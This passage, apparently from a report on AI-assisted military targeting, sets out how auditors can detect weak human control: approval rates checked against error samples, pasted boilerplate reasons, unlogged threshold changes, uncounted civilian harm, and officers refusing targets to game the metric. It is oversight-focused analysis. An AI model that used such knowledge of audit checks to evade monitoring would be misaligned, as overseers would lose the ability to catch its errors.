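A state also owes reparation for its unlawful attacks even if no court convicts anyone. If the United States accepted that its forces had failed to verify the target, the families in Minab would not have to wait for reparation until investigators agreed on who was responsible.

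### Warning signs that an auditor can measure

An auditor can look for four signs of weak control in ordinary records without waiting for a disaster, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What to measure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officers approve almost everything | The approval rate, compared with the error rate in an independent check | The recommendations are very accurate |
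| Nobody records reasons | The share of approvals with a reason specific to the target | An urgent strike, with the reasons added afterwards |
| Thresholds change without authority | Changes in the software's log with no matching order | Engineers adjusted the scale after an update to keep the same level of certainty |
| Nobody counts civilian harm | The share of strikes with no assessment, and the gap between official and independent counts | Investigators cannot reach the site |

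The approval rate becomes informative once an auditor knows how often the system is wrong. Suppose officers approve 995 of 1,000 recommendations, and analysts later check a random sample of the 1,000 against separate evidence and find that about 10 percent are wrong. The full list then has about 100 wrong targets. Even if all five refusals were correct, the officers approved about 95 wrong targets.

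An auditor can easily count missing reasons, but requiring a reason encourages people to paste the same sentence every time. The auditor can also search for identical wording. If 800 of 995 approvals read "valid military objective", the auditor learns no more from those 800 than from blank fields.

To check changes to the threshold, the auditor compares the software's log with the commander's signed orders. If the log shows twelve changes in a month but there are only nine orders, someone made three changes without authority. The auditor should then look up which targets would not have qualified at the authorised threshold, and whether the army attacked them.

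Uncounted civilian harm undermines the other checks, because an army that does not look for its mistakes will calculate a low error rate. An auditor can choose strikes at random so that the unit cannot leave out the doubtful ones. People outside the unit can then compare each strike's file with satellite images, hospital records and reports from groups like Airwars.

Officers who know an auditor is watching the approval rate may refuse targets just to lower it. The auditor can detect this by rechecking a sample of the refused targets too. If 10 percent of the full list is wrong and officers refuse targets at random, about 10 percent of the refused targets will be wrong. The share will be much higher if the officers can recognise errors.
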